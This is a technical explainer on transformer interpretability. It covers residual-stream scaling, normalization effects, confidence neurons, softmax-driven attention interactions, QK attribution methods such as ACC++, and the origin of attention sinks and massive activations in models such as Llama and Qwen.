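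Some new models no longer use a plain running sum. In Moonshot's large open model Kimi K3, components read a weighted combination of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how the model groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and weights at most 9 sources at each read, including the embedding. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) explains that the weights come from a softmax over depth, so the model can give an early output a large weight and avoid diluting it. For circuit analysis, this has a drawback as well as a benefit, because every path between two components now runs through an additional softmax.

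### Consequences for comparing, reading and intervening

The effect of a write depends on which component reads it. The final normalization divides all writes by the same scale before the unembedding, so a vector written in layer 2 has the same direct effect on the logits as an identical one written in layer 40, and direct logit attribution can compare the two. The effect on a component in the middle of the model depends on the length of the write relative to the stream at that point. The raw length of a head's output is therefore a poor measure of its influence unless the researcher also reports the length of the stream.

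Growth also affects the logit lens, a method that applies the final normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate stream to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. Let $\sigma_l$ be the scale of the stream after layer $l$, and let $c$ be what the next layer adds. After folding, and leaving out constant biases,

$$\text{lens}_{l+1} = \frac{\sigma_l}{\sigma_{l+1}}\,\text{lens}_l + \frac{W_U\,c}{\sigma_{l+1}}$$

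When the stream grows by 4.5%, the first factor is about 0.957. A token with a lens logit of 10 then loses 0.43 at a layer that writes nothing relevant to it, so the change in a logit from one layer to the next is not the layer's contribution. Using one scale for every layer fixes this but distorts the early predictions. With the scale from layer 41, the logits at layer 5 shrink to about a fifth of their size, and the predicted probabilities become much too even.

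Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to support their account of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. From about the middle onward, the lens predictions moved closer to the model's final predictions, both in their probabilities and in their top five tokens. A change of scale alters the probabilities but not the ranking, so growing length cannot explain the convergence in the top five tokens.

Stream length also matters for steering, which researchers often use to test what a direction does by adding a multiple of it to the stream. In the example above, a perpendicular steering vector of length 50 turns the stream by 27° at layer 5 but only 6° at layer 41, so a strength that works at one layer may do almost nothing at another. It makes more sense to set the strength as a fraction of the stream's length at that layer and position. Activation patching mostly avoids the problem because the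 replacement activation comes from the same layer of a real run.

Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to reconstruct each stream vector as a sum of a few learned directions, are also sensitive to length. A common version minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the activations of those directions. If the input vectors are $k$ times as long, the squared error grows by a factor of $k^2$ but the penalty only by $k$, so the same penalty coefficient is in effect $k$ times weaker. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, stream length grows enough to make the same coefficient almost five times weaker.

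Researchers usually multiply all the inputs from a layer by one constant, chosen to give them a standard average length, and undo the scaling afterward. This preserves the relative differences in length between tokens, including the outliers. A first token whose vector is 310 times as long as the others can contribute about 96,000 times as much squared error, so it can dominate training unless researchers exclude it. Rescaling each token separately solves this problem, but researchers must then store the original lengths separately, because they determine how much later writes can change each vector's direction.

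### Normalization as a computing element

One of Heimersheim's worries about normalization was that it might do some important computation of its own. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post by Eric Winsor of the AI safety company Conjecture, describes toy networks in which normalization does this. Their only nonlinear step is to divide a vector by its length. Winsor obtained two useful operations by placing ordinary linear layers before this step.

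The first is stretching. If we take points on a circle of radius 1, multiply their horizontal coordinates by 5, and normalize again, a coordinate of 0.5 becomes 0.945 and −0.5 becomes −0.945. Most points end up near the left or right edge, so the operation roughly extracts the sign of the horizontal coordinate. This could, for example, sort temperatures into hot and cold.

The second operation, folding, starts with a shift. If every point on the circle moves 2 units to the right before normalization, the points at 1 and −1 both end up at 1, while a point at 0 ends up at 0.894. This maps the two extremes to the same value and the middle to a different one, much as an absolute value does. A network with three-dimensional hidden layers combined such steps to separate two interlocking spirals. Another network almost completely separated two classes on a sphere divided into eight parts, with neighboring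 parts in opposite classes. Networks of this kind can also learn to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test for image classifiers.

In these examples, the shift is at least as large as the vector. A single write in a language model is usually much smaller than the stream, so the toy results don't show whether trained models use normalization this way.

### Confidence neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that certain neurons in the last MLP change how confident a model is while hardly affecting which token it prefers. Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons, after entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens.

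These neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding does not use. Such a write adds nothing to any logit directly, but it lengthens the stream, so the final normalization shrinks everything the unembedding does use. The write $(0,4)$ in the first worked example had this effect, multiplying the output by 0.6. The same scaling would reduce a 4-logit gap between two tokens to 2.4. If those were the only two tokens, the probability of the favorite would fall from 98% to 92%.

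Stolfo and colleagues searched for neurons that met two criteria. The neuron's output vector $w$ had to be unusually long, and its effect had to be nearly the same for every token in the vocabulary. They measured the second property with

$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \operatorname{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all logits by about the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Such a neuron appears useless, yet training kept its weights large in spite of weight decay, so it probably does something else.

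The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 tokens, so it could respond to every direction, but its response is almost zero for about a dozen of them. All the entropy neurons the team selected wrote almost exclusively to these directions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may contribute to this. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout on the residual stream had more ignored directions than one trained without it.

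To test the mechanism, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss (the model's prediction error) over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the final normalization free to respond and once with its scale frozen at the original value. The share of the effect that runs through normalization is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{effect with frozen scale}}{\text{total effect}}$$

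The paper calls the frozen quantity the direct effect. Freezing made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The mechanism is common, but its importance varies between models, and the paper does not explain why.

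Models appear to use these neurons to hedge their predictions. Preventing one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small from activating above its average slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model already predicted correctly, but raised it where the model was confidently wrong. In one text, GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

The same neuron responds to repetition. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, the model became much more confident on the second occurrence, and the neuron became more active. Holding the neuron at its average activity from the first occurrence reduced the entropy on the second by up to 70%. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, help activate the neuron. Forcing the strongest of these heads to attend only to the first token substantially reduced the neuron's activity. A circuit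 for repeated text therefore includes a component that sets the model's confidence in the copied text.

### Testing the neurons in a norm-free model

A norm-free model allows a stricter test because its final scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium by the length of the output vector divided by LogitVar. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in the original model, the norm-free version and the fine-tuned control. They then replaced these neurons' activations with averages, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

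In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any one of the three neurons raised the loss, and ablating neuron 3144 raised it most. Ablating all three lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, as expected of neurons that set confidence without changing the ranking of tokens. In the norm-free model, the ablations had no measurable effect on entropy or loss, although the neurons still had long output vectors and wrote mainly to ignored directions.

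Fine-tuning explains part of the difference, since the control model also showed weaker effects than the original. Fine-tuning may have slightly reduced the set of ignored directions. But the control model's neurons still worked, so the complete loss of function in the norm-free model comes from the missing normalization. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons shifted the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, so the two criteria may not pick out neurons with the same role in every model. The norm-free models are also overconfident, and the loss of these neurons' function explains only part of that.

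### Why frozen scales hide this computation

The exact formula for the error of direct logit attribution explains why freezing misses these neurons. A confidence neuron's frozen attribution $a$ is close to zero for every logit $\ell$, up to an offset that all tokens share. With $a = 0$, the formula reduces to

$$\text{DE}(c) = -\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell$$

The neuron acts entirely through the normalization scale, which a frozen analysis treats as a constant. The analysis still reproduces the model's logits, because the recorded scale already includes the neuron's effect, but it cannot trace the lower confidence back to the neuron or to the heads that activated it.

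Confidence neurons barely affect the ranking of the tokens, so an analysis that freezes the final normalization scale loses little by leaving them out when it explains why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it can be seriously incomplete as an explanation of how strongly the model prefers "Mary". A researcher can check this by repeating the ablation of Stolfo and colleagues on the task in question, first with the scale frozen and then with it free, and comparing the results.

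## How softmax makes attention weights depend on each other

The softmax in an attention head couples its inputs much as normalization does, because it also divides by a total that depends on every input.

The scores are easier to analyze. With the normalization scales frozen, a score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two streams it compares. For contributions $c_a$ to the query-side stream and $d_b$ to the key-side stream, the expansion into pairs is

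$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b c_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b$$

The weights do not split this way, because each of them depends on all the scores.

### Scores and weights

Suppose a head can attend to three positions with scores 2, 0 and 0. Softmax gives the first position a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1+1) \approx 0.79$. If the second score also rises to 2, the first weight falls to 0.47, although the first score has not changed. Even a complete explanation of the first score therefore could not explain the drop.

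Attention weights also depend on the number of positions. If one position has a score of 2 and all others have a score of 0, its weight is 0.79 among three positions, 0.45 among ten and 0.07 among a hundred. The same match between a query and a key can therefore receive most of the attention in a short prompt and very little in a long one. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head must still assign all its attention even when it has nothing useful to move, which is one reason for attention sinks.

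One quantity after the softmax does stay additive. The ratio of two weights from the same position depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

So a researcher can explain exactly why a head prefers one position to another by subtracting the two expansions term by term. Anything that adds the same amount to every score cancels. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and each key into an average part and a token-specific part, which turns a score into four terms. The term that combines the average query with the token-specific part of the key picks out tokens that the head attends to regardless of the query. The two terms that involve the average key are the same at every key position, so they have no effect on the weights, however large they are.

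Leaving biases aside, the normalization scale at the query position divides every score from that position by the same number, which makes the attention sharper or flatter without changing how the positions rank. Making the scale 10% smaller turns the scores (2, 0, 0) into (2.22, 0, 0) and raises the first weight from 0.79 to 0.82. The scale at a key position changes only the score of that position.

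### The softmax derivative

Gradient-based methods such as attribution patching see the softmax through its derivatives. Dropping the index of the query position,

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1-A_j), \qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j} = -A_j A_k \quad (k \ne j)$$

Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers the others by the same total amount. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is largest at a weight of 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0099 at a weight of 0.99. A head that attends almost entirely to one token therefore has tiny gradients with respect to its scores, even if deleting the largest score would completely change its output. This problem is called saturation, and it does not affect real ablations.

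### Attention self-repair

A related problem also affects ablations. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call it attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. It arises when a head attends to several positions that carry similar information, so losing one of them makes little difference.

Their derivation starts from an output logit $z$ and its gradient with respect to each attention weight, $g_k = \partial z/\partial A_k$. The chain rule gives

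$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = g_j A_j (1-A_j) - \sum_{k\neq j} g_k A_k A_j$$

Because the weights sum to 1, $1-A_j$ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

A term in this sum is small if position $k$ has little weight, or if attention to $k$ would affect the output about as much as attention to $j$. When every position with substantial weight carries a similar value, one of these conditions holds for every $k$, and the gradient nearly vanishes. To make this precise, call a position significant if its weight exceeds some small $\epsilon$. If $g$ is the same at all significant positions, then for each of them

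$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, A_j \sum_{k:\,A_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values of (1, 1, 0), which give an output of 1. If a researcher removes the first score, all the weight moves to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1, because the weight moves to the first position. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Testing the scores one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

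In this example, the gradient with respect to the first weight is 1, but the gradient with respect to the first score is 0. The gradient with respect to the second score is also 0, so adding the two doesn't reveal their joint effect. A gradient describes tiny changes, and lowering both scores slightly moves almost no weight to the third position. Single ablations miss the effect because of redundancy, and gradients miss even the joint effect because the softmax is saturated.

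To check that this happens in real models, the team selected the top 1% of attention weights by importance, measured as the product $g_j A_j$. They kept the cases where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and $g$ varied by less than 10% across those positions (its standard deviation relative to its mean). They then removed the two largest scores, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on the FEVER fact-checking dataset, removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects.

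The team found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which the team chose only to get a countable set of examples. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 heads, each computing a new set of weights at every token, so even a thousand cases are a small share of the total. The test confirms that the mechanism works as derived, but it provides little evidence of how much the mechanism distorts a typical circuit, because the team selected cases that met the mechanism's conditions.

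The choice between measuring the joint effect and the separate effects depends on what the researcher wants to change. A write at one key position changes only that position's score, so if another position can take its place, the write was dispensable. A write at the query position can change the scores of both key positions at once, and then the separate effects are misleading. Edin and colleagues propose a modified gradient that approximates the joint effect, but it assumes that all interacting scores always change together, which they acknowledge is naive.

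The vanishing gradients may also be part of the reason why attribution patching remained inaccurate in the GPT-2 Small without normalization.

### Tracing scores back to features

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on a given prompt, using frozen attention patterns. The graphs originally left out what caused those patterns, which made them useless for many prompts. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced QK attribution, a method that supplies part of this missing explanation.

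The method starts with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer. They rewrite the stream at position $i$ as a sum of feature directions $v_a$, each multiplied by its activation $f_a^i$, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error $e_i$ that the features fail to capture. If there is a normalization layer in front of the head, the researchers first linearize it. They then insert the sums on both sides of the score and multiply out:

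$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b'} f_a^i f_{b'}^j \; v_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_{b'} \;+\; \text{terms with the bias or the errors}$$

The terms add up to the whole score. Ranking them by size gives a list of feature pairs, such as a query-side feature for a first name and a key-side feature for a title like "Aunt". The list is useful only if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports an example in which the interactions are quite sparse, with one pair interacting far more strongly than any other.

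A model has hundreds of heads, so the researchers also need to know which ones to look at. For each edge in an attribution graph, they calculate how much of it passes through each head. Take a source feature at position $p$ with direction $v_s$ and activation $f_s$, and a target feature in the next layer at position $q$ with direction $v_t$ and activation $f_t$. The part of the edge that runs through attention is

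$$\sum_h f_s f_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{qp}$$

Each term is the "head loading" of one head. The researchers take the heads with the largest loadings and identify the feature pairs that produce their scores.

This calculation is simple only between neighboring layers. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Kamath and colleagues put a sparse autoencoder at every layer and draw edges only from one layer to the next. This makes edges through MLPs nonlinear, unlike in the earlier graphs, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt in question.

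### Induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The earlier graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model copied the name.

The new analysis found two stages. In the first, heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates a feature for tokens that follow "Aunt". These heads' attention scores come mainly from query-side features for first names that match key-side features for titles. In the second stage, heads at the last "Aunt" attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally" to the output. This is the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described in small models, except that the match also depends on the tokens'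 meaning.

To test the second stage, the researchers selected the 3% to 10% of heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only where those heads compute their keys, so the values the heads copy stayed the same. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

The intervention required so many heads because later heads appeared to compensate by starting to attend to "Sally". When the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough. This is self-repair between heads, whereas the redundancy that Edin and colleagues describe is between positions within a head.

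One score can have several independent causes, as in the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue". At the second "Mary", query-side "Mary" features matched key-side features for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The two groups had no strong cross terms between them. The constant bias on the query side also favored names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

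Features for sound can play the same role. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "fuzzy" induction head for poetry, which attends from the middle of "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". An induction head that copies exact text would attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In this head, the leading interactions involve a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

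### Multiple choice, opposites and true statements

In another test, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). It answered "B". The earlier graph showed only an edge from the letter "B" to the output.

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to identify a small set of heads that attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. The query-side bias contributes to this, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, they suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, either alone or while adding them to the tokens of A or C. The steering changed the model's answer, which they regard as validating the mechanism. They could not work out how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because that part of the graph ran through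 sparse autoencoder errors.

For the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the scores of the relevant heads depended on query-side features for opposites and key-side features for adjectives. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model predict near-synonyms of "petit" such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a compatible result for a model trained to use few attention connections. When that model gives "small" as the opposite of "large", five late-layer query-key pairs carry 80% of the total attribution from "large" to "small", and features for both "opposite" and "large" drive the keys.

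The most surprising case was how Haiku answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Haiku did not clearly seem to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the one in the question. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, and "red" did the reverse. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

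### Why other positions lost

These interventions show that the listed features matter. But as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge, QK attribution explains only the scores, while the attention pattern comes from competition between scores at different positions.

Suppose a head chooses between two names. A general preference for names adds 4 to both scores, and a match with "aunt" adds 2 to the first, so the scores are 6 and 4 and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The general preference is the largest term in the first score, but it doesn't affect the choice because it raises both scores equally. The match causes the whole difference, so ranking the terms of a single score by size would give the wrong order of importance for this choice.

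The method provides the information needed to correct this, because it can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms that keep a head from attending there. But the researchers still have to look for the important terms by hand. They can subtract one score's terms from the other's when there are two plausible candidates, but there is no single difference to explain when there are hundreds of positions.

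### Rotary encoding, query-key normalization and score capping

The bilinear formula is a simplification for many current models, which modify the queries and keys before computing the score or modify the score before the softmax.

One such change is rotary position encoding, the rotation of queries and keys according to position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$,

$$s_{ij} = (R_i W_Q x_i)\cdot(R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

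The fastest-turning pair of coordinates usually rotates by 1 radian per token. If a query and a key both have length 1 and point along the first coordinate in this pair, they contribute 1 to the score at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.99 at distance three. A head combines many such pairs, most of which turn much more slowly, so the total changes less abruptly with distance. But a table of feature interactions is still valid only for one distance.

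Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep a single query-key matrix for each head. They replace each token's vector $x_i$ with a vector $\tilde x_i$ for which $W_Q \tilde x_i = R_i W_Q x_i$, and do the same on the key side. Such vectors exist if the query and key matrices have full rank, and the calculation is numerically reliable in the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 models they checked. The new vectors give exactly the original scores. This moves the dependence on position from the matrix to the vectors, so a feature's direction changes with its position.

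Query-key normalization, which Qwen3 and Gemma 3 use, is closer to the problem with LayerNorm. These models normalize each query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and each key $k_j = W_K x_j$ separately within every head. Leaving out the learned gains and any rotation, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sigma(q_i)\,\sigma(k_j)}$$

The query's scale is the same for all scores from a position, so it affects only how sharp the attention is. The key's scale differs between positions and depends on every feature in the key. As in the first worked example on normalization, if the query is $(1,0)$, adding $(0,4)$ to a key of $(3,0)$ lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. QK attribution would assign zero to the addition if it froze the key's scale.

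However, because the model rescales the query and key, the scale of the layer's earlier normalization cancels out of the score, apart from the effects of biases and the small constant $\epsilon$. That scale still affects the values that the head moves.

Gemma 2 caps each attention score separately, replacing a score $s$ with $50\tanh(s/50)$, which keeps it between −50 and 50. Small scores hardly change, but large ones move closer together. Raw scores of 50 and 55 become 38.1 and 40.0, so the second position gets about 7 times the weight of the first, compared with 148 times without the cap. The raw score can still be expanded into feature pairs, but equal terms no longer cancel exactly between positions, because adding the same amount changes the capped score less where the raw score is already high.

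### Tracing a single attention decision

Franco and Crovella developed a different approach, which takes its directions from the model's weights and needs no trained autoencoder. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, apply the singular value decomposition to each head's query-key matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which pairs one query-side direction $u_k$ with one key-side direction $v_k$, so that

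$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pair $k$. In GPT-2 Small, each score has 64 such terms. On sentences where the model has to pick the right one of two names, 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score, and often just two or three. Part of this sparsity comes from the selection rule, which discards the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. But the number of terms also fits what the heads do. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on a single pair of directions, while one that looks for identical tokens used many.

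The selected directions also make it easier to see which earlier heads influenced the score. Many unrelated heads seemed important when the researchers counted everything that earlier heads had written, but known connections stood out when they counted only what those heads had written along the selected directions. Removing these small signals usually made GPT-2 Small worse at the task and strengthening them made it better, even though the changes barely altered the stream's direction.

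This first version traced only scores, and only in cases where a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first. Franco and Crovella (2025) then included the competing positions in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their method, ACC, looks for the smallest set of earlier writes whose removal would have stopped the head from attending to a given token. To keep the calculation linear, ACC replaces the softmax with relative attention, which their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines as the score of a position minus the average score of all the others.

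Relative attention is positive whenever a position gets more than an equal share of the weight. But the average of the other scores is a poor summary of them, because the softmax responds mostly to the largest. The first position has a relative attention of 2 for both the scores (2, 0, 0) and the scores (2, 4, −4), but its weight is 0.79 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

ACC++, the 2026 version by Franco and colleagues, works with the actual weight. For a head that attends from one token to another, it splits the stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate cause. If candidate $c$ contributes $C_{ck}$ to the score of position $k$, its importance for the weight on position $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

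$$\int_0^1 p_j(t)\left(C_{cj} - \sum_k p_k(t)\, C_{ck}\right) dt$$

Here $p(t)$ is the attention weights after multiplying all scores by $t$. The expression in parentheses compares what the candidate adds to the chosen score with what it adds on average to all the scores, so a candidate that raises them all equally gets zero. The integral runs from uniform attention to the real pattern, so the result doesn't rely only on the gradient at the real pattern, which nearly vanishes when a head is saturated. The importances of all candidates add up to the weight minus its value under uniform attention. This splits the weight additively, but the split depends on the path chosen for the integral.

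ACC++ then removes the most important candidates one by one, recomputing the softmax each time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the main two-name experiments, the threshold was about 0.17 for a 15-token prompt. ACC++ treats the removed candidates as the explanation for the weight and repeats the search on each earlier head among them. The resulting circuits for the two-name task are much smaller than those from ACC.

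| Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Using the real softmax explains only part of the reduction. ACC++ also defines its candidates more narrowly than ACC, which chose components and directions separately.

Tracing single prompts revealed differences that averages over many prompts can hide. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depends on the order of the names. If the right name comes second in the opening pair, as "Kelly" does after "Jack", several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a later head uses that mark to find it. If the right name comes first, the same later head instead receives signals related to more general sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary more with the wording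 of the sentence.

Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals and to judge the descriptions. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, because a description only has to fit a signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text. The features in QK attribution have an advantage in interpretability, because sparse autoencoders are trained to separate different meanings, but ACC++ works directly on the original model and needs only one run per prompt.

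Another limitation of ACC++ is that it can identify an MLP that wrote an important signal, but not what caused the MLP to write it. It also explains the weight on one position without showing whether that weight affected the output. In the example by Edin and colleagues, with weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0), ACC++ could find the causes of the first weight, yet removing them would leave the head's output unchanged if the second position gained the lost weight. Explaining the output therefore also requires ablating the traced signals and checking the logits.

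## Attention sinks and massive activations

Because softmax weights always sum to 1, a head that copies names still has to attend somewhere in a sentence without names. To write almost nothing, it must put its weight on a position $j$ whose value, $W_{OV}x_j$, is close to zero, unless the values it collects cancel. Most trained transformers develop such a position, usually at the first token. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

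Suppose ordinary tokens have values of length 1 and the first token has a value of length 0.05. A head that gives 95% of its weight to the first token then writes a vector of length at most 0.1. But softmax divides the weight among all tokens, so the score the first token needs to get 95% rises with the number of other tokens. If the others all score 0, the first token needs a score of 7.5 among 100 other tokens and 9.9 among 1,000.

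### Discovery and prevalence

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation to 2019, when researchers described "null attention" in a language model and a similar "no-op" pattern in BERT, an early text-encoding transformer. The term "attention sink" comes from a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues, who wanted language models to process endless streams of text efficiently by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. Rizwan and colleagues recount that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of memory, when the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens permanently in memory fixed the problem, although those tokens carried almost no meaning.

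The first token is often a special beginning-of-text marker (BOS). It is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in the Llama 3.1 models that placed more than 80% of their attention on this token on average. These heads made up 46% of all heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, which has 16,128 heads.

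An attention sink lets a head write almost nothing when the pattern it responds to is absent. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Of the value vectors that Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, the one at BOS had the smallest norm and the one at the apostrophe had the largest. The head therefore writes a large update after an apostrophe and almost nothing otherwise. Other heads switch off for whole types of text. One head in Llama 2 7B attends to varied positions in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

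### How massive activations form and disappear

A sink needs a key that attracts many different queries in almost any text. In many models, this key depends on massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few positions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) traced these values through models from the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks write them into the stream, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

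| Model | Number of blocks | Values appear | Values disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | Block 4 (MLP of layer 2) | Block 62 (MLP of layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | Block 14 (MLP of layer 7) | Blocks 70 and 72 (MLPs of layers 35 and 36) |

The count treats each layer's attention and MLP as separate blocks. Between the two ends, the other blocks' writes to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the residual stream carries the large values along. This sudden jump is separate from the stream's gradual growth with depth.

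The early MLPs can produce such large values because they multiply two readings of the same input. Write $g_n$ and $u_n$ for the vectors with which neuron $n$ reads the normalized stream $\tilde x$, and $w_{kn}$ for its output weight to coordinate $k$. The MLP then writes

$$m_k = \sum_n w_{kn}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_n\cdot\tilde x)\,(u_n\cdot\tilde x)$$

For the affected tokens, the curved function SiLU returns nearly its own input, so $m_k$ becomes a quadratic function of $\tilde x$. In the coordinates with massive activations, a single direction $s$ dominates this function. Since $\tilde x$ has length $\sqrt d$,

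$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde x$ and $s$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant set by the weights. Llama 2 7B has $d = 4096$. For an input unrelated to $s$, $\cos^2\theta$ is typically around 1/4096, so the output is around $\lambda_k$. A perfectly aligned input gives an output 4,096 times as large. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, which explains why they all become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

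The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. All its attention weights are 1, so each attention block applies the same fixed matrix to its normalized stream in every prompt. According to Sun and colleagues, these fixed maps turn the vector toward $s$ whatever the token is. They tested every vocabulary item in first position in seven models, and at least 98.4% developed massive activations in each model. Periods and newlines can develop them later in a text because early heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself, much as they do at the first token.

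Normalization then turns these huge values into nearly constant ones. For example, a stream vector with 4,096 coordinates, of which one is 2,000, another is 1,000 and the rest have a typical size of 1, has a length of about 2,237. After RMSNorm, the two large coordinates are 57.2 and 28.6, and the others are about 0.03 instead of about 1. Everything specific to the token is still in the stream, but it makes up very little of the next component's input. Two such vectors that agree only in the large coordinates have a cosine similarity above 0.999.

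As a result, a head computes almost the same key for these tokens in every prompt. Sun and colleagues describe the vectors as implicit parameters, since they behave like learned constants even though the model recomputes them each time. A head becomes a sink head if its queries usually lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of ordinary tokens.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, where massive activations arise in layer 7. The normalization gain before that layer's MLP also contributes by enlarging the first token more than the others before the MLP amplifies it. After layer 7, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input they tried. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so a shared first token can't explain this.

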